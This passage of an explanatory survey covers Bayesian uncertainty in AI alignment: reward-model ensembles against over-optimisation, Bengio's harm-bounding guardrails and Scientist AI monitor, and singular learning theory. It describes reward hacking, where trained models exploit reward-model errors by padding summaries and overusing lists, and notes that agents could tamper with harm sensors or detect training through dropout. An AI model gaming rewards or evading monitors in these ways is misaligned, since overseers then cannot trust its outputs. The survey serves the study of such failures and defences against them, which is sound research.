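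A developer can use the scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

In both cases, an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If 1,000 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, too, a reward model can be accurate on average, but optimisation can concentrate on the answers where its errors are large and positive.

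Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without human raters. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled the comparisons, and smaller "proxy" models learned from its labels. As the researchers optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

gold score = αd − βd², where d = √KL

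The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and falls back to its starting value at a divergence of 25. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

One defence is to stop optimizing before the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. They derived this from a simplified model, and it closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M, so going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons would justify raising K by about 23%. But such a limit applies to good and overrated answers alike, and an uncertainty estimate might distinguish them.

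### Three reward models and an odd answer

Suppose three reward models are trained on the same comparisons. They give similar scores to an ordinary answer, but one gives a far too high score to an odd answer unlike anything in the data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine such scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table uses λ = 0.5.

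| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Odd | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | −0.75 |

Model A alone would score the odd answer much higher than the ordinary one. The mean still ranks the odd answer slightly higher, because one large error can outweigh two sensible scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the ordinary answer higher. The minimum has no setting to tune, but it can be too cautious, since one model's mistakenly low score can rule out a good answer.

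Bayes' rule does not by itself recommend this caution. Averaging over a posterior gives the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes another Bayesian treatment, in which the probability that an answer is optimal is proportional to e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective score of

β log E[e^(r/β)]

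which is never below the mean. With β = 1, the odd answer's score rises to 4.9, while the ordinary answer stays at 2.0. A developer who wants to penalise disagreement therefore needs a separate reason, such as guarding against the worst reward that the data still allow.

### Disagreement that hardly tracked error

The example assumes that reward models disagree where they are wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Every member of the ensemble started from the same pre-trained language model, which had 417 million weights in the main experiments. The members differed in their randomly initialized last layer and the comparisons they trained on.

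The researchers selected 4,096 comparisons for the ensemble to learn from, each from 16 random candidates. Selecting the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most worked no better than selecting at random. To find out why, the researchers replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, so a calibration test would not have revealed this weak correlation.

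Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because it stays close to what that model has already learned, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggested that several smaller language models, each pre-trained separately, might give better uncertainty estimates than one large model.

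### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues used ensembles to stop a language model from exploiting its reward model. They had a "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights label answers to 46,000 prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five proxy reward models on these labels, which differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of the data.

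In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-weight proxies raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 75% with the flipped labels and about 30% without them. Using the ensemble's minimum or a variance penalty avoided over-optimisation, but using the mean led to it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

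These are good results, but the flipped labels were random, and human errors follow patterns. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note that human raters often rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. If most of the training labels favour longer answers, all five reward models can learn to favour them too.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On data similar to their training data, the reward models were almost equally accurate, but two models with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

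They then compared ensembles of five reward models on choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward model (3 billion weights) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pre-training | 87.3% |
| Five models, separate pre-training | 90.0% |

Pre-training each member separately more than doubled the gain from an ensemble, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, but it also takes far more compute. The choice between the mean and more cautious rules made little difference here, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

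Even these ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the comparisons used to train the assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. A language model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

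If the three models in the earlier example had all scored the odd answer 4.0, its mean, minimum and variance-penalised scores would also have been 4.0. Eisenstein and colleagues think that optimisation pushes answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that MC dropout may fail in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that using different random seeds or different models does not guarantee different errors, so a more varied ensemble may not solve the problem.

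### One model from several

To save memory and computation, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three separate final layers, and reached about the same gold score as with three full reward models. Ramé and colleagues went further and merged the reward models into one. They fine-tuned M copies of the same pre-trained model with slightly different settings, then averaged their weights:

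φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

Averaging the networks' weights works here because a shared starting point keeps the fine-tuned networks close enough together, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce one that doesn't work. The method therefore depends on the similarity that Gleave and Irving had blamed for poor uncertainty estimates.

Ramé and colleagues trained two language models to write summaries, one using an average of six reward models and the other using the best single reward model. A larger language model rated the first model's summaries higher 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models delayed over-optimisation but did not improve the best result.

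The merged model also memorised fewer wrong labels than an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of the training runs learn to use a feature of the text, an ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while the merged model gives it one proportional to p². Suppose 90% of runs learn to check whether a summary covers the main point, and 20% pick up a quirk from mislabelled examples. An ensemble weights them 0.9 and 0.2, and the merged model 0.81 and 0.04. But a quirk that every run learns keeps its full weight, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a shared preference for length would probably survive.

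They also acknowledge that a merged model outputs one score, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. But it needs no more computation to run than a single reward model, which made it practical for developers. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among the rewards used to train that family of open models. This one example does not show that the method became standard, and the method kept the better scores that come from averaging several models but gave up the uncertainty estimate.

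### Rabbits and ducks

Ian Osband, who had objected to MC dropout in 2016, later helped develop a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty with less computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) begins with a drawing that a network classifies as a rabbit or a duck with probability 0.5 each. This uncertainty may be aleatoric, because people disagree about the drawing, or epistemic, because the network lacks data. The network's joint prediction of two people's labels can distinguish between these cases.

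| Labels from two people | People are split | Network lacks data |
|---|---|---|
| Both "rabbit" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both "duck" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0 |

If the network merely lacks data, the first label settles the second. An epistemic neural network can express this because it takes a random number or list of numbers z, called an index, as well as the input x. Its joint prediction is an average over z:

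P(y₁, y₂) = E_z[p(y₁ | x, z) × p(y₂ | x, z)]

If the predictions change with z, more data could settle the answer. In an ensemble, z identifies which member makes the prediction.

Their own design, the epinet, adds a small network to an ordinary one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the ordinary network's output, φ(x) is some of its internal signals, and σ is the small network. Part of σ is random and stays fixed, like the fixed networks that Osband had added to ensembles in 2018. The large network runs only once per input, however many values of z one tries. On ImageNet, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, and the whole model had fewer weights than two of those networks. Its classification error barely changed, so an accuracy table would not have shown the benefit.

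Osband and colleagues proved that any Bayesian neural network can be written as an epistemic neural network, but some epistemic neural networks, including the epinet, cannot be written as a distribution over the original network's weights.

### Asking people fewer questions

Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work. Choosing more informative comparisons could save much of that time. The best-performing method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an epistemic neural network and proposed each answer with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best one. The language model stayed fixed while the reward model was trained.

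In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma model with 9 billion weights writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to a reward model each predict which answer in a pair people would choose. The algorithm selects for comparison the pair on which these predictions vary most, and it updates both the Gemma model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons.

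One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". As in the tumour example, a single reward model might output 0.5 for both pairs, which would hide the difference between them.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. If each comparison took five minutes, that would cut about eight years of work to less than ten months. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons would match a billion, but this projection extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the size of its largest dataset.

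Only part of the tenfold saving comes from the uncertainty estimate. Updating both models continuously already beat ordinary training with random pairs, given a small correction to stop performance from collapsing. The feedback was also simulated by a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlike real people's.

The result still contrasts with that of Gleave and Irving, who had warned that a fixed pool of comparisons might understate the benefit of choosing which ones to label. Asghari and colleagues drew new answers from a model that kept improving, and their fixed random networks made the predictions more varied. Either difference could explain their better result.

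A tenfold saving in comparisons may also correspond to a fairly small improvement in the answers. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The law assumes that the pairs are chosen without using the rewards, so it does not limit methods that choose pairs while learning.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertain answers and reports that training then needs fewer comparisons. This is the opposite of how uncertainty was used in the over-optimisation experiments. A bonus makes sense while people are still judging the answers, but the same uncertainty is a reason for caution once the developer stops asking them.

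### Bayesian reward models and direct checks

Reward models with an explicit posterior remain a research subject. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes sampling from a posterior over rewards as intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) take on a smaller problem. They build each answer's reward from a few non-negative hidden factors and use variational inference to estimate a distribution over those factors. They report substantially less over-optimisation and better results under distribution shift. These gains may not come from the uncertainty estimate, because the method also pushes the model to rely on few factors, which is meant to suppress biases towards length and style.

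*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts a penalty from the reward, but uses an uncertainty estimate meant specifically to detect atypical answers. This is close to what Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended after their ensembles failed. Such an estimate might catch an answer that all the reward models overrate, if that answer is also unusual.

For some tasks, developers can avoid learned scores. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works. Gemma 3's training used both kinds of check alongside its reward models. Where such a check exists, there is no reward model to exploit, so there is less need for an ensemble.

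The checks can also be faulty. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a lenient fallback rule in an answer checker let training drift on three of four Qwen models, so later runs used a stricter checker. Before training, a small Llama model scored 28.8% with the lenient rule and 23.8% with the strict one, which suggests about one in six accepted answers should have failed. Five copies of the lenient checker would all have accepted those answers, so the developer has to find and fix the fault in the program.

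No program can check whether advice is helpful or a summary is well judged, so developers still need people's preferences, or a model of them, for such tasks. Eisenstein's ensembles failed to prevent needless lists and padded summaries on these tasks.

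## 2023 to 2026: Bayesian ideas in alignment theory and interpretability

Reward-model ensembles did not detect mistakes that all their members had learned from the same comparisons. Two other research programmes use a posterior in ways that the 2015 methods did not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, changed his research direction in 2023 because of the rapid progress of private laboratories, according to LawZero, the non-profit he later founded. He wants an AI to estimate how plausible different theories of the world are and use those estimates to block harmful actions. In singular learning theory, researchers study the posterior over a network's weights to find out what the network has learned, rather than to put error bars on its answers.

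### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider how to judge whether an action is safe when several theories fit the data and it is unknown which one is right. Combining the theories' predictions may underestimate the risk, because the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. A safer rule is to allow an action only if even the theory that predicts the highest risk of harm puts that risk low. But a large set of theories will usually include one that predicts harm from every action, so the rule should count only theories that are plausible enough.

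In the mathematical version, a theory τ assigns probabilities to observations, and the posterior P(τ | D) measures its plausibility after the data D. Harm is a yes-or-no event H. For a proposed action x, each theory gives a probability of harm, P(H | x, τ). Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Their bound is

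P(H | x, τ*) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ) among the theories kept

where τ* is the true theory. It holds for all actions and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory generated the data. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Otherwise its probability stays above α, and since the total for any group of theories is at most 1, it stays on the list.

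Suppose an agent running a waterworks proposes to raise the pressure in an old pipe, and harm means the pipe bursts. Three theories each started with a probability of 1/3, and repair records have since changed those probabilities.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of total for itself and theories above | Probability of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
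| The pipe is worn | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| The pipe is cracked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is 0.077. If the operator accepts risks up to 0.15, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. For the bound to hold with at least 90% probability, α must be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. With α = 0.03, all three theories stay on the list, the bound is 0.90, and a guardrail that uses the bound blocks the action.

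The operator then orders an ultrasound inspection that misses one crack in ten, and it finds no crack. The probability of a crack falls to about 0.5%, which removes that theory from the list. The bound drops to 0.10, and the agent can raise the pressure. With α = 0.1, the guardrail would have excluded the crack theory even before the inspection, but the guarantee would have held with a probability of only about 70%.

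### What the bound assumes

The true theory must be on the original list with a prior probability above zero. Amodei and colleagues had worried about the case where no available model matches reality. A longer list makes this less likely but also makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally probable theories, a 90% guarantee requires an α below one in ten million, so a theory with almost no support could block an action.

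Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for independent observations from a fixed source, using a simpler rule. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. For the pipe, the products are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.045, so it picks the crack. After enough data, this theory's estimate of harm is never below the true one. But the result does not establish how much data is enough, and the assumption of a fixed source fails when an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

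Both results also need a definition of harm and a way to compute the posterior. Placing the prior on theories avoids one objection to weight priors, since an engineer can have reasons to think that a pipe is cracked but hardly any to think that a particular weight is 0.3. However, a complete theory of everything relevant to an action would usually be too large to compute with, and Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem.

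The earlier argument that uncertainty does not solve misalignment applies here too, but less strongly. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when sensors record harm make the same predictions while the sensors work, so data cannot separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before there are any data about tampering. This works only if someone included the true theory from the start.

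### Asking when theories disagree

The oracle builds on earlier designs for agents that ask for help. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible theories and can hand control to a human mentor. In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda described an agent that imitates a person and asks that person for help when its plausible models of them make different predictions.

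Suppose the waterworks agent has three plausible models of a human operator, which give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 that the operator would wait, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 that the operator would raise the pressure. The imitating agent uses the lowest figure for each action, so it waits with probability 0.3 and raises the pressure with probability 0.1. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.6, which would fall to zero if the models agreed completely.

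This is close to Gal's idea of passing uncertain cases to a person, but the disagreement is between explicit models rather than dropout passes. The oracle adapts a theorem from the 2022 work to decide which theories to keep, but it vetoes actions instead of asking about them, so it can guard an agent that someone else designed. A veto can leave the agent with nothing to do, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit this over-caution.

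### Exploding slot machines

Their experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and individual rewards varied randomly around that average. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. There were 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

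The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guardrail. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With a high α, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, and was sometimes worse on both reward and explosions. A 90% guarantee with 1,024 equally probable theories would require an α below about 0.0001, at the cautious end of the range.

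The threshold for acceptable risk also mattered. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have about a 93% chance of an explosion during the game. Limiting the risk of each action is therefore not enough for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

The Bayesian part of this proposal is the posterior over theories. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate that posterior, and the network could have ordinary fixed weights. The network would make mistakes, and they ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit those mistakes. Training a language model against a reward model creates the same problem. In the 2024 work, the guardrail was tested only on the slot machine and had no connection to a deployed system.

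### A predictor that explains what people write

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a fuller design called Scientist AI. Its central part is a Predictor, which receives a statement y and a context x and estimates

P(y | x, D) = the posterior probability of y, given x and the training data D

The statements are sentences that can be true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The Predictor has no memory between questions, and its answers are not meant to serve any goal.

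Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so they may also learn to imitate the motives of the people who wrote it. To avoid this, Scientist AI's training data would separate facts from claims. If a thousand websites state that a supplement cures colds, the data would record a thousand events of the form "this site stated that the supplement cures colds". "The supplement cures colds" would be a separate statement with its own probability, and the Predictor would also account for other explanations of the websites' claims, such as that the sites sell the supplement. In principle, the Predictor could then assign a low probability to a popular myth that semantic entropy would miss.

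The second requirement is that training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions by how well they did after deployment. This rules out much of what developers now do, including reinforcement learning from users' approval. If a prediction affects the world, developers can add the result to the dataset for a new training run, but only as another event to explain.

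A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It takes two estimated probabilities of a specified harm, one if the system answers and one if it does not, and converts them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold. If answering raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds rise by 0.69. If it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.35, they rise by only 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds 50 times as much risk.

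This guardrail uses the Predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories, with a safety margin for errors. The 2024 oracle instead searched for the most cautious plausible theory. In the pipe example, this guardrail would start from the average of 0.077 rather than the most cautious theory's estimate of 0.90.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

An imperfect Predictor might still help to cause harm by repeatedly underestimating it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They group Predictors by training loss, which measures the distance from the true posterior, and prove that

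probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

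For R, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 important turns in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the number is so small only because the example does. A Predictor with one false belief about how distressed people write could misjudge every conversation in the same way, just as a whole ensemble of reward models came to favour lists.

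R is also hard to measure. A network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so nobody could collect a useful sample of low-loss networks by drawing weights at random. The researchers acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but could not confirm it on their own. For C, they argue that training does not select for dangerous Predictors if it never rewards consequences. That is plausible for deliberate steering, but training could still favour a harmful pattern of errors by accident.

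They answer several other objections:

- Most text consists of claims, so the Predictor might not learn what it means for a statement outside science to be true. The design makes it estimate the truth of each claim as part of explaining why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues describe the assumption that this will generalise as one to test.
- Some predictions affect their own outcome, such as a forecast that a bank will fail. The Predictor would estimate the effect of publishing each possible forecast, and separate code that people can inspect would choose between forecasts that are consistent with their own effects.
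- A network may contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. The design asks for explanations in plain language and checks that their probabilities fit together, but this does not cover knowledge that the network cannot put into words.
- Nobody can calculate the exact posterior. The system would use safety margins and decline to answer when the approximation might be poor. The guarantees of accuracy apply only in the limit of enough data and computation.

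The posterior itself may also fail to reflect a danger, as in the dead-pixel experiments. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The argument addresses the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

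### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Scientist AI's first planned use is to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

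LawZero's public output so far has been mainly research. The 2026 paper specifies what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. In another study listed by LawZero, researchers tested whether Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect interference with their internal signals. All the models could tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed with dropout or random noise, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers have used dropout in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise from dropout that it is being trained. The study used other developers' models and did not test a Scientist AI.

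Critics argue that the design may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it could be ready too late because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. A guardrail would not have to write software or prove theorems as well as the model it monitors, which weakens the second objection, but it would still have to predict the effects of that model's actions.

### Many settings of the weights, one function

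Singular learning theory keeps the posterior over weights but uses it to study a different question. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which different weights can produce the same function. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) lists the order of the units and the way they activate as two sources of this redundancy in neural networks.

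There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to rearrange a hidden layer of 50 units, along with their connections, without changing the network's outputs. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and bias that feed into a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it also leaves the outputs unchanged. If the weights leading out of a unit are zero, those leading in can have any value. Rearrangements give separate copies of the same network, while the other changes give continuous lines or surfaces of equivalent parameter settings.

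Along such a line the loss is flat. The curvature there is zero, so the bell curve of a Laplace approximation would be infinitely wide in that direction unless the prior limited it. Singular learning theory instead measures how the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the formula

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

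V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many nearby settings work almost equally well.

The table shows this for two weights, a and b, that can each range from −1 to 1.

| Loss | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ | m |
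|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (ab)² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |
| a⁴ | 1.26 | 0.40 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the first row, the data determine both weights, and λ is half the number of weights, as in classical statistics. In the second row, b has no effect. The last row has the same best settings as the second, but the loss rises more slowly around them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same point, that two losses can have identical minima but different values of λ.

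The coefficient affects how the posterior divides its probability between different solutions. With n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the negative log of a solution's posterior probability is

n × (average loss) + λ × log n + constant

Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.001 lower than another's, but a λ 2 higher. With 10,000 examples, its better fit raises its relative log probability by 10 and its greater complexity lowers it by 18.4, so the simpler solution gets most of the probability. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 23, and the more accurate solution gets most of it. This makes precise an idea from the dispute with Gelada and Buckman, that a posterior depends on how much of the space of weights each kind of function occupies.

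### Sampling around a trained network

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a version of the coefficient for the area around one trained network. The standard estimate samples settings w near the trained weights w* from

p(w) ∝ exp[ −(n / log n) × L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ]

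L is the average training loss. The last term acts like a spring that holds the samples near w*, and γ sets its stiffness. The sampler is usually SGLD, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps. Dividing by log n also warms the posterior, whereas the cold posteriors of Wenzel and colleagues had sharpened it. The estimate is then

λ ≈ (n / log n) × [average loss of the samples − L(w*)]

With 10,000 examples, n / log n is 1,086. If the samples' average loss is 0.02 higher than the trained network's, λ is about 1,086 × 0.02, or 22. If the network has 1,000 weights and the data fully determined all of them, λ would be 500, so the network is far simpler than its number of weights suggests.

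The Bayesian part is a posterior over weights, limited to those near one solution. Nobody averages the sampled networks' predictions or uses their disagreement as a warning. The method produces a single number describing the trained network and leaves the network unchanged.

### Experiments on language models

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while they trained a language model with about 3 million weights. The coefficient's rises, falls and plateaus divided training into stages. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and later formed the attention patterns that let it continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. These changes were much harder to see in the loss curve alone. The same year, George Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for separate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier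 words to use, and could sort the heads by what they did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the coefficient also captures differences in complexity between finished models trained in different ways, even when their training losses are similar. This could matter for safety because two models with the same loss may behave differently on new inputs.

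*Patterning* (2026) describes an attempt to control which solution a model learns. The researchers measured how the posterior around a small language model would respond to changes in its training data. By giving some data more weight, they could speed up or delay the formation of the circuit that continues repeated text. They also trained models to check whether brackets balance, a task in which several algorithms can fit the training data perfectly. One algorithm might only count brackets and accept ")(", while another tracks nesting and rejects it. By targeting the coefficients of the competing solutions, they could influence which one the model learned.

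The delivery robot that might learn to follow red doors has the same problem. Choosing data that make the intended solution more probable would be better than detecting the wrong one later. But a low coefficient means only that a solution is simple, and a simple solution may not be the one people want. A developer would therefore need to know which solutions were possible and which to favour.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

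Bayesian influence functions use the same kind of sampling to find which training examples affected an answer. The classical method estimates how the trained weights would change if one example counted slightly more. This requires inverting the Hessian, the curvature matrix that is too large to compute for a big model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the Hessian also has no inverse when the loss is flat in some directions.

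The Bayesian version samples networks near the trained one and records the loss of each on the training example and on the answer being investigated. The influence is

influence of example i = −Cov(loss on example i, loss on the answer)

where Cov is the covariance across the samples. The minus sign means that a positive covariance corresponds to a lower loss on the answer if the example counts more.

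| Sampled network | Loss on the answer | Loss on example A | Loss on example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

For example A, the covariance is 0.03, because networks that do worse on A also do worse on the answer. Giving A more weight should therefore make the answer more probable. For example B, the covariance is zero, so B probably had little effect on the answer. A real calculation needs many more samples, because four could easily show a pattern by chance.

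The researchers report that the method scales to models with billions of weights and matches the best classical approximations. It is particularly efficient for a few targeted questions, because the classical methods need a large calculation before they can answer the first one. A developer could use it to look for the training text behind a dangerous answer. So far, experiments have tested both this method and the learning coefficient as research methods, and none has included a safety check on a deployed model.

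### Does training behave like Bayesian inference?

The theory's exact results concern Bayesian prediction, but developers train networks by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The posterior may give most of its probability to a simple solution that training never reaches, or training may stop at a more complex one first. In the 2024 experiments, changes in the coefficient matched changes in what a model had learned. This is encouraging, but a match in small models does not prove that training follows the posterior.

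A second difficulty is measurement. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a rival measure of volume and criticises the spring term as ad hoc. If the spring is too stiff, the samples miss part of the region around the trained weights, and if it is too weak, they move into other solutions. The paper also notes that SGLD can need many passes through the data before its samples settle, while the rival method gives a reasonable estimate from a few samples.

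The standard definition also assumes that the trained network is at a local minimum of the loss. A large language model is trained on most of its data only once, and its loss may still be falling when training ends. The sampler can then find settings with a lower loss than the trained network, which makes the estimate of λ too low or even negative, although a true coefficient is always positive. The rival measure avoids this by counting the nearby settings whose outputs stay close to the trained network's, whether or not its loss is at a minimum.
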